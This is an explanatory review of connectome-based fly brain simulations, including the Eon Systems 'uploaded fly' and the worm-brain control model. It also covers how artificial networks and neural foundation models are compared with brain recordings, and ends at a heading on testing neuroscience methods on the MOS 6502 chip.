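Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, tested how far the wiring gets you if you ignore nearly everything else. They simulated 127,400 neurons of the female fly's brain as identical leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. The equations for each are

dV/dt = (g − (V − V_rest)) / 20 ms

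dg/dt = −g / 5 ms

V is the neuron's voltage and g is the input it is receiving. When a connected neuron fires, g changes 1.8 milliseconds later by 0.275 mV for each synapse between the two. g rises if the sending neuron's transmitter is excitatory and falls if it is inhibitory. The 0.275 mV was the only value the researchers were free to choose, and they took the other constants from earlier work on flies.

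A spike arriving through 100 excitatory synapses adds 27.5 mV to g, but g fades so quickly that the voltage rises by only about 4.3 mV. The threshold is 7 mV above rest, so the neuron fires if two such spikes arrive together, but not if one arrives alone.

The researchers first tested the model on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the tube's largest segment. In the model, activating the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes per second made MN9 fire in every simulation. When the researchers randomly shuffled the weights among the connections, it fired in only 1 of 100. Activating the sugar neurons on one side drove the MN9 on the opposite side more strongly than the one on the same side, which fits the way a fly curves its proboscis towards food.

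In a broader test, researchers used light to activate each of 106 types of neuron in the feeding region of living flies and watched for the proboscis to lift. Of the 11 types the model predicted would lift it, 10 did, as did 4 of the 95 it predicted would not. The model was 95% accurate, but answering "no" every time would have been 87% accurate, because only 14 types lifted the proboscis. Finding 10 of those 14 with one false alarm is more impressive.

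The model also made new predictions. Earlier work had suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model, these neurons suppressed MN9, though not enough to stop it from firing when the sugar signal was strong. When the researchers activated these neurons in flies with light, the proboscis response to weak sugar water fell, but the flies still responded to strong sugar water, whereas activating bitter-sensing neurons abolished that response.

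The second behaviour was grooming, which flies do when something disturbs their antennae. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect to the same grooming neuron, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly excite the grooming neuron, and recordings from flies confirmed this. In the simulation, three inhibitory neurons blocked the second group, which you would otherwise expect to excite the grooming neuron too, given its 78 synapses.

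Of the model's 164 testable predictions, 91% agreed with experiments. Without the screen of 106 neuron types, where "no" was usually the right answer, the figure was 84%. The model missed the effect of a neuron type called Phantom, which makes a real fly extend its proboscis, apparently by inhibiting a neuron that inhibits feeding. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting a silent neuron changes nothing. The model also missed Usnea, a type that flies need for feeding. Disabling a gene for processing neuropeptides in those cells had the same effect as silencing them, so Usnea probably works through neuropeptides, which the model leaves out.

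This is the best evidence so far for something like the view that units and weights alone determine what a brain computes. It covers two short pathways from sense organ to movement, and mostly concerns whether a neuron fires at all. Shiu and colleagues did not expect their model's firing rates to be accurate. The model leaves out hunger, learning and electrical junctions.

### Training a network that has the fly's wiring

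Janne Lappalainen, Srinivas Turaga and colleagues took a different approach to the fly's visual system, also in 2024. They used the connectome to set which cells connect and with how many synapses, and used training to find the quantities the connectome lacks.

*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) describes the network's design. The network has 64 cell types repeated across 721 columns, one column for each point in the fly's view, which makes about 45,000 neurons and 1.5 million connections. Cells of the same type share the same properties, so training had to find only 734 numbers: 65 time constants, 65 resting voltages and 604 scaling factors that convert synapse counts into strengths. There are 65 time constants and resting voltages because one cell type has two compartments, each with its own values. A separate small network read the cells' activity, and the researchers trained both networks on clips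 from an animated film to estimate optic flow, the direction and speed of movement at each point in the image.

They did this 50 times and got 50 different networks. They used no recordings from neurons, but the networks predicted the preferences that other laboratories had measured in many of the fly's cell types. This is a stronger result than fitting a model to recordings and then predicting more of them, because the wiring and a plausible task were enough to recover part of how the cells respond.

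The 50 networks do not all work the same way, though. Flies detect motion with cells called T4 and T5, each of which prefers movement in one direction. One subtype of T4 preferred opposite directions in two groups of the trained networks, yet the groups' average errors on the task were 5.297 and 5.316, so you couldn't tell from the task scores alone which group was more like a fly. The task is also hard for these networks. The ten best had a median error of 5.31, compared with 5.77 for always answering "no movement".

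Dhawan compared the networks with ordinary image-processing networks trained on the same task without a connectome, and found that both kinds responded to one motion illusion much as flies do. Flies also turn when they look at a stationary pattern of brightness gradients. Dhawan expected at least 35 of the 50 connectome-based networks to signal motion in the direction flies turn, but only 3 did so for either version of the pattern, and none did for both. When Dhawan silenced T4 and T5, 40 networks lost most of their ability to judge motion in a set of eight clips, while the other ten kept more of it. An explanation that holds for one of these networks may therefore be wrong for another network or for the fly.

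### Why the wiring leaves activity undetermined

Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar showed in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025 that a connectome often doesn't determine a network's activity, because networks with the same connections can have very different activity if their neurons differ in other ways. They also found that recording from a small, well-chosen set of the neurons remedies this.

A chain of three neurons shows why a wiring diagram alone can leave a network's activity undetermined, and why a few recordings can help. Neuron A excites B, and B excites C, through synapses of known weight 1. The gains of B and C, meaning how strongly each responds to its input, are unknown. If A fires 10 times a second, C fires at 10 × (gain of B) × (gain of C). Suppose a recording shows C firing 4 times a second. The two gains must then multiply to 0.4, but they could be 0.5 and 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5,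 or many other pairs. If a second recording shows B firing 5 times a second, B's gain is 0.5 and C's is 0.8. Recording from A instead would not have separated the gains, so the choice of neurons matters. In a large network with many loops, each neuron's activity depends on the properties of many others, so a few recordings can reveal a lot about the rest of the network.

The missing quantities also make it hard to show that a particular piece of wiring matters. Researchers usually test this by comparing a model that has the real connections with one that has shuffled connections. If the model with the real connections performs better, they conclude that the wiring is important for the job. Yeyuan Liu of the University of Virginia examined this argument in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (November 2026).

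One of Liu's test cases is the mushroom body, where flies learn which smells predict reward or punishment. A smell activates some of the 5,177 Kenyon cells, which connect to 96 output neurons. If dopamine arrives while a Kenyon cell is active, that cell's synapses weaken. The simulated fly learned 60 smells in a row and was scored on the share it still got right at the end. Besides the connections, the model needs seven quantities that nobody has measured properly, such as how many Kenyon cells respond to a smell and how fast the synapses change.

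Liu compared the real wiring with shuffled wiring in three ways. In the usual comparison, the modeller adjusts the unmeasured quantities until the real wiring works, then gives the shuffled wiring the same settings. This favours the real wiring, because the settings were chosen for it. In a fairer comparison, the modeller tunes each wiring separately and compares their best results. But the best settings may be ones that no fly has, so the third comparison limits this separate tuning to settings that agree with independent measurements.

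| Advantage of the real wiring | Settings tuned for the real wiring | Each wiring tuned separately | Separate tuning within measured limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom body: which Kenyon cells connect to which outputs | +0.09 | +0.09 | −0.09 |
| Mushroom body: separate dopamine pathways for reward and punishment | +0.22 | +0.40 | +0.22 |
| Compass: memory for a heading in the dark, against full rewiring | +0.72 | about +0.6 | no measurement available |

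The mushroom-body scores are shares of smells remembered, so 0.09 is nine percentage points. The compass has a different score.

The Kenyon-cell result reverses depending on the share of active cells that belong to one subtype, called α′β′, which makes up 17.7% of all Kenyon cells. In the model, the real wiring learns well when that share is low and badly when it is high. Shuffling the outputs mixes the subtypes together, so the share doesn't affect how well the shuffled wiring learns. Anyone who adjusts the model until it learns will therefore end up with few active α′β′ cells. But these are the most excitable Kenyon cells, so they should make up more than 17.7% of the active ones. When the model meets that condition, the shuffled wiring learns better than the real wiring.

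Calcium imaging suggests that a typical smell activates about 30% of the α′β′ cells, and 10% and 7% of the other two subtypes. Given the number of cells in each subtype, α′β′ cells make up about 44% of the active ones. With that share, the model with the real wiring learned adequately in only 1 of 120 settings and remembered 51% of the smells, which is close to chance. Real flies do learn smells, so the model must be missing something, and its poor results don't show that the fly's wiring is bad.

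Two other claims held up in every comparison Liu could make. Keeping the dopamine signals for reward and punishment separate improves learning, and the fly's compass needs its ring-shaped wiring to remember a heading. The real compass circuit held its bump of activity in 42% of 400 settings, and a fully rewired one never did. Even here, the usual comparison exaggerates the real wiring's advantage. When Liu tuned the settings for one of two shuffled versions of part of the compass, that version beat the other by 0.18 on average, although neither was real.

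Shiu and colleagues seem to have tested the shuffled weights in the usual way, with settings chosen for the real brain. With a different synapse strength, more than 1 in 100 shuffled brains might have responded to sugar. The predictions they checked in living flies don't have this weakness, because a fly's response doesn't depend on the model's settings.

Another way around the problem is to tune nothing. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (Therianos, 2026) simulated the larva's wiring with identical neurons and compared it with 1,000 rewired versions in which every neuron kept its number of partners and its total outgoing weight. The overall strength of the response was almost the same in all of them, so it depends on these coarse statistics. But when a few inputs were active, activity stayed within about a fifth of the neurons in the real wiring and spread to two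 thirds in the rewired versions. Exact wiring seems to matter most for where signals go. Real neurons are not identical, though, so this describes the wiring and not the activity of a living larva.

### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. A video showed a display of brain activity beside a virtual fly that walked towards slices of banana, stopped to clean dust off its antennae and then ate. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon contrasted this with projects that rely on machine learning instead of brain data. The announcement, as reposted in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, attributed the behaviours to "the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics". It also put the brain model's accuracy at predicting movement at 95%, which matches the score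 in Shiu and colleagues' 106-type screen.

Eon Systems explained the system on 10 March in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The system consists mostly of parts that other researchers had published. The brain model is by Shiu and colleagues (Philip Shiu now works at Eon), and the visual system is by Lappalainen and colleagues. The body is NeuroMechFly, a physical simulation with 87 joints based on X-ray scans of a real fly. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes signals from the virtual senses to the brain and from the brain to the body.

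A real fly's brain sends commands down more than 1,000 descending neurons to its nerve cord, which works out the movements of each leg. Eon's simulated fly has no nerve cord. Its program reads a handful of neurons, including two for turning, one for walking forwards and MN9 for feeding, and passes their activity to controllers that had already learned to imitate the movements of real flies. Eon's engineers decided by hand how strongly each neuron should affect, say, turning speed. They compare this to predicting what a car will do from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine. They called the visual activity in the video "decorative" because it had little influence on what the fly did.

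Neuroscientists objected at once. Turaga, who helped build the visual model, told The Transmitter (*'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*) that any random network connected to NeuroMechFly in this way might produce a walking fly. Eon had not published the details of its method, so nobody could check whether the connectome made any difference.

The Transmitter reported that Eon joined the parts using deep reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. But Eon says it set the links by hand and used controllers trained by imitation, and it describes reinforcement learning as an alternative. Eon is the better source on its own method, but Turaga's objection applies in both cases, because the controllers could walk before anyone connected a brain to them.

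Whether sugar on the virtual leg makes MN9 fire does depend on the connectome's wiring. Shiu and colleagues had already shown this in 2024 without a simulated body, in simulations where shuffling the connection weights usually broke the link. The wiring helps select which behaviour comes next, but most of what the viewer sees comes from the controllers. A short list of rules, such as "groom when dusty" and "eat when touching sugar", would probably produce a similar video.

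Shiu largely accepted the criticism, telling The Transmitter that it was "fair to say that this is not a full blown copy of a fly". He said he would have preferred to call it a digital twin or an embodied model, and that the company had partly wanted to show that such work is no longer science fiction. Eon Systems had also written that its results did not prove that structure alone could recover all of a fly's behaviour. The technical account was careful, but the word "uploaded" implied far more than that account claimed.

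### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington released *The digital sphinx* (2026), which they had begun in December. The group connected the wiring of a worm, which has no legs, to a simulated fly body. They kept the worm network's settings fixed and placed an ordinary artificial network on either side of it, one to feed it signals from the fly's body and one to turn its activity into leg movements. They trained these two networks by reinforcement learning until the simulated body walked with movements that matched a real fly's.

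Realistic walking is therefore poor evidence that the brain in the middle is correct, because the trained networks around it can make up for a wrong one. The group suggested that a randomly connected network would have done equally well, but did not test this. In comments published with the preprint, eLife reviewers asked for this control and also asked how much the result depends on walking. Worms crawl by bending rhythmically, so their wiring may supply a real rhythm that the trained networks only had to convert into steps. One reviewer suspected that it would be harder to get a worm's brain to navigate by sight or hold a heading, and doubted that the model was as scientifically meaningless as the group claimed.

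The same reviewer asked whether someone who didn't know the brain came from a worm could have told from the trained model alone that it was wrong. They probably couldn't have if they looked only at the walking. They would have had to look inside the network, or predict what happens when a particular neuron stops working and then test that prediction in a fly, as Shiu and colleagues did.

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a network with the connections of the whole fly brain to control a simulated fly, and it needed less practice than several other networks. This suggests that the wiring is a helpful starting point for learning to move, but it doesn't show that the trained network moves the body the way a fly's brain does.

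A map of the connections also doesn't show which neurons a behaviour needs. Pugliese and colleagues removed neurons from a connectome-based simulation of walking until a circuit of 148 remained. Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *ApproxBrain*, confirmed that these 148 are enough in that simulation, and that removing any one of the circuit's three interneurons stops it from working. When they allowed the rhythm to be slightly less accurate, other sets of neurons were also enough. The 148-neuron circuit reportedly keeps the rhythm but no longer changes its speed when the stimulus changes, so whether it is enough for walking depends on which features of walking it has to reproduce.

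### What an emulation would need

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish between simulating a brain and emulating it. By their distinction, at least the walking of Eon's fly is a simulation, because it comes from controllers that learned to copy walking. Shiu co-wrote their report, which came out six months before the video.

Zanichelli and colleagues grade models on several separate scales, including the accuracy of the connections, the share of neurons included, the detail of each neuron, learning and chemical signals. Shiu and colleagues' model does well on the first two because it uses measured connections and includes 127,400 neurons, about 91% of the 139,255 in the finished map. Zanichelli and colleagues require 90% before they call a model "whole brain". The model is in the middle of the scale for neuron detail because it uses point neurons. It is at the bottom for learning and chemical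 signals because its synapses never change and it has no neuromodulators.

Zanichelli and colleagues think that a real emulation requires recordings of the brain at work, a map of its structure, and a simulation that interacts with a body. The maps are progressing fastest. No one has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with every spike visible, and researchers very rarely have both recordings and a connectome from the same individual. Several sets of model parameters also often fit the same recordings equally well. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want many more experiments that stimulate particular neurons and measure the effect on others, like those behind the worm signal atlas.

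Nobody knows how much detail a brain emulation would need, and experts disagree about whether it would have to include individual molecules, glial cells, hormones or the rest of the body. They also have no agreed test of success. Zanichelli and colleagues argue that predicting activity is too weak a standard, and that a model should also behave correctly in a body and respond correctly when someone interferes with it.

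Computing power is a smaller obstacle than it might seem. One estimate is that simulating a mouse brain with simple neurons would take about 0.1 petaflops (10¹⁴ calculations a second), which a single modern graphics chip can manage. The simulation would also need fast links between chips, because it would take one to two terabytes of memory, several times what one chip holds. Simulations close to the size of a human brain have run on large clusters, but they used simplified neurons and had no map of a real brain's connections to copy.

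Zanichelli and colleagues propose starting with worms, young zebrafish and flies, where researchers could measure connections, molecules and activity in the same animal and learn which details a model can omit. They expect a complete map of a mouse brain to be feasible long before anyone can record from most of its neurons. A mouse emulation would then depend on rules, learned from the smaller animals, for predicting a neuron's behavior from its shape and molecules.

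## Artificial networks as models of the brain

The fly models start from a wiring diagram, which nobody has for a monkey or a person. Researchers who study larger brains often start instead with an artificial network that has learned a task, such as naming the objects in photographs, and check whether its activity resembles the activity in a brain.

### How researchers compare a network with a brain

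They begin by showing both the same images, sounds or sentences. Suppose a monkey looks at 3,000 photographs while electrodes record from neurons in its visual cortex. A program runs the same photographs through the network and saves the activity of every unit in one layer. No unit corresponds to a particular neuron, so the researchers fit a linear map, which predicts a neuron's response as a weighted sum of the units' activities:

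ŷ = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + c

x₁, x₂ and so on are the units' activities for one photograph, and ŷ is the predicted response. The researchers fit the β values to four fifths of the photographs, with a penalty on large values because a layer can have more units than there are photographs. Then they predict the neuron's responses to the remaining fifth, and repeat this until they have held out every photograph once. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real responses, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) used this procedure in *System Identification of Neural Systems* and took the median score across neurons.

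A neuron responds differently to the same photograph on different occasions, so even a perfect model would not score 1. Many researchers correct for this by dividing a model's score by the highest possible score. If a perfect model would score 0.7 and the network scores 0.42, the corrected score is 0.6. Others square the corrected score and report that the network explains 36% of the explainable variation. All three numbers describe the same result, so published scores are hard to compare.

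### From cat neurons to language models

The networks used in these comparisons draw partly on neuroscience. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from the primary visual cortex of cats. Some neurons, which they called simple cells, responded to an edge at one angle in one position. Complex cells responded to an edge at their preferred angle anywhere within a small area. They proposed that a complex cell receives input from several simple cells that prefer the same angle in slightly different positions.

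In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built an artificial network with alternating layers of these two types. In the late 1980s Yann LeCun and colleagues trained similar networks with backpropagation. These convolutional networks apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. In 2012 one of them, AlexNet, won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

Two years later Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues compared many such networks with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques. The better a network recognised objects, the better it predicted the neurons' responses. The last layer of their best network accounted for about half of the explainable variation in those responses, although they had trained the network only to recognise objects. Engineers had copied the idea of simple and complex cells from the start of the visual pathway but had built in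 nothing about neurons near its end, so the match there was a discovery.

The link between accuracy and prediction has since weakened. *Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (2026) points out that making networks better at recognising objects does not reliably improve their predictions of neural activity. Han and colleagues compared networks of very different designs with macaque recordings. In three of the four visual areas, the networks' scores were almost the same (standard deviation about 0.02). The exception was the primary visual cortex, where the three best networks came from a family designed to copy known properties of its neurons.

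Research on language followed a similar course, mostly with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). fMRI measures blood oxygenation, which rises a few seconds after neurons become active. Each measurement covers a voxel, a small block of tissue containing at least tens of thousands of neurons. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues reported that the best language models predicted nearly all the explainable variation in one set of scans of people reading sentences.

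Part of that success came from how they split the data into training and test sets. The sentences belonged to short passages, and scans taken close together in time resemble each other whatever the person is reading. A random split puts sentences from the same passage in both sets. Nima Hadidi and colleagues later showed that, with such a split, a trivial model based only on which sentences were close together outperformed the language models. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) used the same scans but held out whole passages to avoid this problem.

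### Models trained on recordings

In the past few years, researchers have also trained large networks directly on brain recordings. They call these networks foundation models because each one learns from many animals or people and then needs little data to adapt to a new individual.

In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) trained the shared core of their model on 15 hours of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in the visual cortex of eight mice watching videos. For each new mouse, they left the core unchanged and fitted only the parts that account for the animal's eye position and behaviour and that connect the core to its neurons. The noise-corrected correlation between predicted and recorded responses passed 0.65 with less than 30 minutes of data from each new mouse, while models trained from scratch on one mouse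 needed more than an hour.

The model had learned only from natural videos, but it also predicted responses to drifting stripes and moving dots. A network that had learned shortcuts that work only on natural videos should fail this test, much as the transformer that predicted planetary orbits failed when tested on gravity.

*OmniMouse* (Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues, 2026) used far more data, from 2.3 million neurons in 73 mice. Its model predicts one second of a neuron's activity, with a correlation of 0.25 when given only the preceding second of activity and 0.37 when given the video and the activity of 256 other neurons. These scores look lower than those of Wang and colleagues partly because they are not corrected for noise. More recordings kept improving the predictions, but models with more than 80 million parameters were hardly better than smaller ones. The researchers conclude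 that they are short of data rather than computing power. They also say that such large models are hard to interpret, which limits what biologists can learn from them.

The largest effort with people so far is Meta's TRIBE v2, a model that predicts fMRI responses to video, sound and text. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) describes the work, which used more than 1,000 hours of scans from 720 people, 25 of whom supplied the main training data. In the cleanest dataset from the other participants, the model's predictions had a correlation of nearly 0.4 with the group's average response. A typical participant's own scan had about half that correlation with the average, because a single scan contains noise that averaging reduces.

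Researchers at Meta AI also repeated earlier experiments on their model, TRIBE v2, instead of on people. For pictures of faces, places, bodies and written words, the model predicted the most activity in the areas that earlier research had linked to each category. It predicts slow changes in blood oxygenation, not the activity of individual neurons, so *Introducing TRIBE v2* overstates what the model does by calling it a digital twin of human neural activity.

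On 2 November 2026 Stanford University announced the Stanford Digital Brain Project. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the project plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, or around 140 hours per person. The total would be about twelve times as much as TRIBE v2 had. Private donors are funding the project, chiefly the investor Mark Stevens and his wife Mary, and Stanford would not say how much they are giving.

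Participants will watch, listen, remember and describe scenes while researchers record their brain activity. A powerful fMRI scanner locates the activity to about a millimetre. A wearable helmet measures the magnetic fields that neurons' currents produce, which gives millisecond timing but a much less precise location. Yamins, now at Stanford, told Chan (2026), in *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain*, that the aims include working out where to intervene to move a brain from a diseased state to a healthy one. As of 11 November the team was still waiting for ethics approval to recruit participants.

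Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *The Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) hypothesises that a model that matches both kinds of recording and people's behaviour might reveal activity in more detail than either method can measure, rivalling electrodes inside the brain. However, if two neurons in a voxel have a combined activity of 10, the scanner gives the same reading whether each contributes 5 or one contributes all 10. Timing and behaviour can rule out some of the possibilities, but nobody knows whether they rule out enough.

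Models that predict neural responses are useful even without that extra detail. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes using a model to search more than a million images per neuron, more than any animal could view, for those predicted to excite or suppress it most. The researchers acknowledge that their conclusions rest heavily on simulated responses. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* used a similar model to find neurons that require a fixed pattern in one part of their receptive field but allow many patterns in the rest, and checked the predictions in living mice. These findings show what a neuron responds to, but not how the circuit produces the response.

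### Why a good score does not reveal the mechanism

A linear map can predict a neuron's response equally well from a layer's units or from certain mixtures of them, so its accuracy doesn't show which units the layer has. Suppose a layer has two units, unit 1 responding to faces and unit 2 to houses, and the best prediction of a neuron's response is 2 × unit 1 + unit 2. Now replace the units with two mixtures, 0.6 × unit 1 + 0.8 × unit 2 and −0.8 × unit 1 + 0.6 × unit 2, which rotates the axes on which we plot the activity. Twice the first mixture minus the second gives exactly the same prediction.

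| | Face | House | Face and house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Unit 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| First mixture | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Second mixture | −4 | 3 | −1 |
| Prediction: 2 × unit 1 + unit 2 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Prediction: 2 × first mixture − second mixture | 10 | 5 | 15 |

The predictions are identical because the fitted map undoes the rotation. The penalty on large β values is also the same, since 2² + 1² equals 2² + (−1)². We therefore cannot use the score to determine whether the brain has separate cells for faces and houses or cells that respond to both. The same is true for any rotation of a layer of any size. Another popular method checks whether images that produce similar activity in the network also do so in the brain. Rotation preserves all distances between the points, so this method usually doesn't detect it either, as *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) points out.

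Researchers have to compare individual units to find out whether those units correspond to places in the brain. De Varda and colleagues matched each voxel with the one language model unit that followed it most closely on the training sentences, then tested that pair on new sentences. They repeated this after rotating the models' units at random. Rotation reduced the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one set of scans and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other, and it lowered the score of all 12 models they tried. A rotation chosen to give the best match did better than the original units. So individual units in these models have something in common with places in the brain, but the effect and the correlations are small.

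A good score can also point to the wrong kind of network. Han and colleagues tested this by using artificial networks as stand-in brains. They took the activity of a known network as if it were a set of recordings, then scored six candidates, one of which had the same design. They added no noise, so the task was much easier than it would be with a real brain. The linear map usually picked the right design, but for several layers it did not. For example, it matched layers of a network without loops to a recurrent one. Someone studying a real brain this way could conclude that it uses feedback when it doesn't. (The evidence for feedback in monkeys described earlier is safer, because it also includes the timing of responses and the effects of a drug.)

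*Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) proposes a stricter test, which scores how well units predict neurons and how well neurons predict units. A network with many units that match nothing in the recordings can do well on the first score but should do badly on the second. The test would still not detect a rotation, because a linear map can undo one in either direction.

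Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, has a more general objection. "You can't explain one black box with another black box," she told The Brown Daily Herald (*AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience*, 2026). *Why neural foundation models work*, an opinion article in The Transmitter, raises the possibility that these models have too many parameters for anyone to extract a short explanation like Newton's laws. Padamsey's worry about the supercomputer is the same. Neuroscientists have not settled the matter. Bing Wen Brunton, whose group put a worm's wiring in a fly's body, and Patrick Mineault debated it in *The Journal of Neuroscience* in November 2026, according to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026).

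An artificial network is also a black box, but it is easier to examine than a brain because researchers can record every unit and change any weight. *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026) suggests treating networks the way biologists treat flies or mice, as systems to manipulate and study.

### The argument over vision

In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (*Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, 2023), the most thorough critique of these comparisons, Jeffrey Bowers, Gaurav Malhotra and colleagues argued that the usual tests use photographs in which many features vary together, so a network can predict brain responses for the wrong reason. For example, a network might recognise animals by their skin while the brain recognises them by their outline. In ordinary photographs, elephant skin nearly always comes with an elephant's shape, so the network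 and the brain will group the photographs in much the same way, and the fitted map will predict well.

A controlled experiment can separate the effects of shape and texture. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed people and networks pictures such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People mostly saw a cat, while standard networks tended to answer "elephant". Bowers and colleagues said that networks explain hardly any findings from psychology experiments like this one, in which researchers change one thing at a time. They wanted the field to run more such experiments and pay less attention to rankings of networks.

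The journal printed replies from many researchers. Tal Golan, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues answered that artificial networks are a language for stating hypotheses, so one network's failure is evidence only against that network. Changing the training can change the result, as Geirhos and colleagues had already found when networks trained on pictures with misleading textures relied more on shape. DiCarlo, Yamins and others argued that a theory of vision has to start from an actual image and produce a prediction, which few theories other than artificial networks can do. They also said the psychologists' findings should become part of the tests.

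These replies make a good case for continuing to use networks, but they don't justify inferring a shared mechanism from a high score. Han and colleagues have shown that this inference can fail even when the correct model is among the candidates. Some later results also support Bowers. *Shared texture-like representations* attributes the match between networks and human vision to texture-like features rather than overall form. Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses*, found systematic differences between the brain areas that respond selectively to faces, scenes, bodies or words and the network units that seem to have the same selectivity.

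### Which biological details matter

One of the mixtures in the face-and-house example had an activity of −4, which is impossible for a firing rate. Rotation leaves a network's predictions unchanged, but Whittington and Dorrell argue that the two constraints they add to a basic network, non-negative firing and limited energy use, largely determine what individual neurons do.

Their example has two neurons that must represent two unrelated quantities, a and b. Suppose each can be anywhere between −10 and 10, with all combinations equally likely. If each neuron represents one quantity, the rates can be

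10 + a and 10 + b

The 10 keeps the rates from falling below zero. The two neurons together fire 20 spikes per second on average. If the neurons mix the quantities through a rotation of 45 degrees, the rates become

14.1 + 0.71(a + b) and 14.1 + 0.71(a − b)

Since a + b can fall to −20, each neuron needs a baseline of 14.1 spikes per second, and together they average 28.3. That is 41% more spikes than the brain would need to carry the same information with one neuron for each quantity, so an efficient brain should use separate neurons.

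This depends on which combinations of a and b occur. If a and b are never extreme together, so that their sizes never add up to more than 10, then a + b never falls below −10. The mixed neurons then need a baseline of only 7.1 and together average about 14 spikes per second, compared with 20 for the separate ones, so mixing takes fewer spikes. Whittington and Dorrell say that this condition explains when the firing patterns of grid cells bend towards rewards. A theory that predicts both when neurons should mix quantities and when they should not is much easier to refute than one that only fits recordings.

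Other simple constraints have similar effects. When modellers penalize long connections, units with similar preferences end up close together, and the network develops maps like those in the visual cortex. Networks trained to track position can develop the hexagonal firing patterns of grid cells when their activity must be non-negative and their energy use is limited.

Whittington and Dorrell separate details that limit which algorithms a brain can use from details that merely help it run them. In a computer, the size of the memory is a limit, but the chemical treatment of the silicon is not. They expect the following to have little influence on the brain's algorithms in most known cases:

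- ion channels, spiking and rhythms
- dendrites, glia and the balance between excitation and inhibition
- the rules and molecular machinery of plasticity

They think neuromodulators, transmitters, cortical layers and local circuits affect how a brain carries out an algorithm but not which algorithm it uses. Their exceptions include neurons that compute with spike times, neurons with electrical events that differ from ordinary spikes, and dopamine, which can mark memories for later replay.

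The evidence against Whittington and Dorrell includes dendrites that compute XOR in a model of a human neuron, and a neuropeptide that adds a second rhythm to a crab's stomach circuit. The lobster circuits that Prinz and colleagues simulated produced nearly the same rhythm with very different ion channels and synapses. We can ignore those differences when explaining the steps in the rhythm, as Whittington and Dorrell would expect, but not when predicting how a particular lobster will respond to a drug. This distinction resolves some of the conflict, because their thesis, if true, would help explain brains in general without showing that units and weights alone determine what a given brain computes.

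Neuromodulators are harder to ignore. In the self-exciting unit described earlier, a change in gain determined whether the circuit held a memory for two seconds or lost it almost at once, so it is difficult to describe the two cases as the same algorithm carried out in different ways.

Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases*, found that measured details of the cortex can help a network learn. They gave recurrent networks the positions of real neurons from mouse visual cortex and starting weights derived from correlations in those neurons' activity. These networks were 86.5 to 98.5% accurate on three decision tasks, whereas several networks without such details stayed near chance on the two harder ones. But shuffling which neuron received which starting weights made no significant difference, so the benefit did not depend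 on copying the circuit neuron by neuron. The result is also about how easily a network learns, and does not show whether the trained network uses the mouse's algorithm.

Whittington and Dorrell draw most of their examples from navigation, memory and the prefrontal cortex, where researchers have clearer ideas about what the brain computes and how. They consider their thesis far from substantiated, especially for vision, the subject of most comparisons between networks and brains.

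## What the methods of neuroscience can reveal

Researchers can test a model of the brain only against recordings and experiments, so they need to know how much these can reveal. That is hard to judge by studying brains, because nobody knows the right answer in advance. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) therefore applies neuroscience's usual methods to a computer chip, which engineers already understand completely.

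### A chip with three behaviours

The chip was the MOS 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple I. A nearly identical version ran Atari's game console. It has 3,510 transistors, which act as electrical switches. A team of enthusiasts had dissolved the casing of several chips in acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how every transistor was connected. The simulation built from this wiring diagram is accurate enough to run the original games.

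Jonas and Kording treated the chip as an animal and three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as its behaviours. They simulated the first ten seconds of each game without a player, because the simulation ran far too slowly for anyone to play. They counted a spike whenever a transistor switched from off to on. They could record every transistor perfectly and disable any one of them, which nobody can do with a brain's neurons.

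They also knew what a good explanation would look like. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two small stores called registers. The circuit that adds is made of one-digit adders, which are made of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. A useful method should lead at least part of the way to this description.

### What each method found

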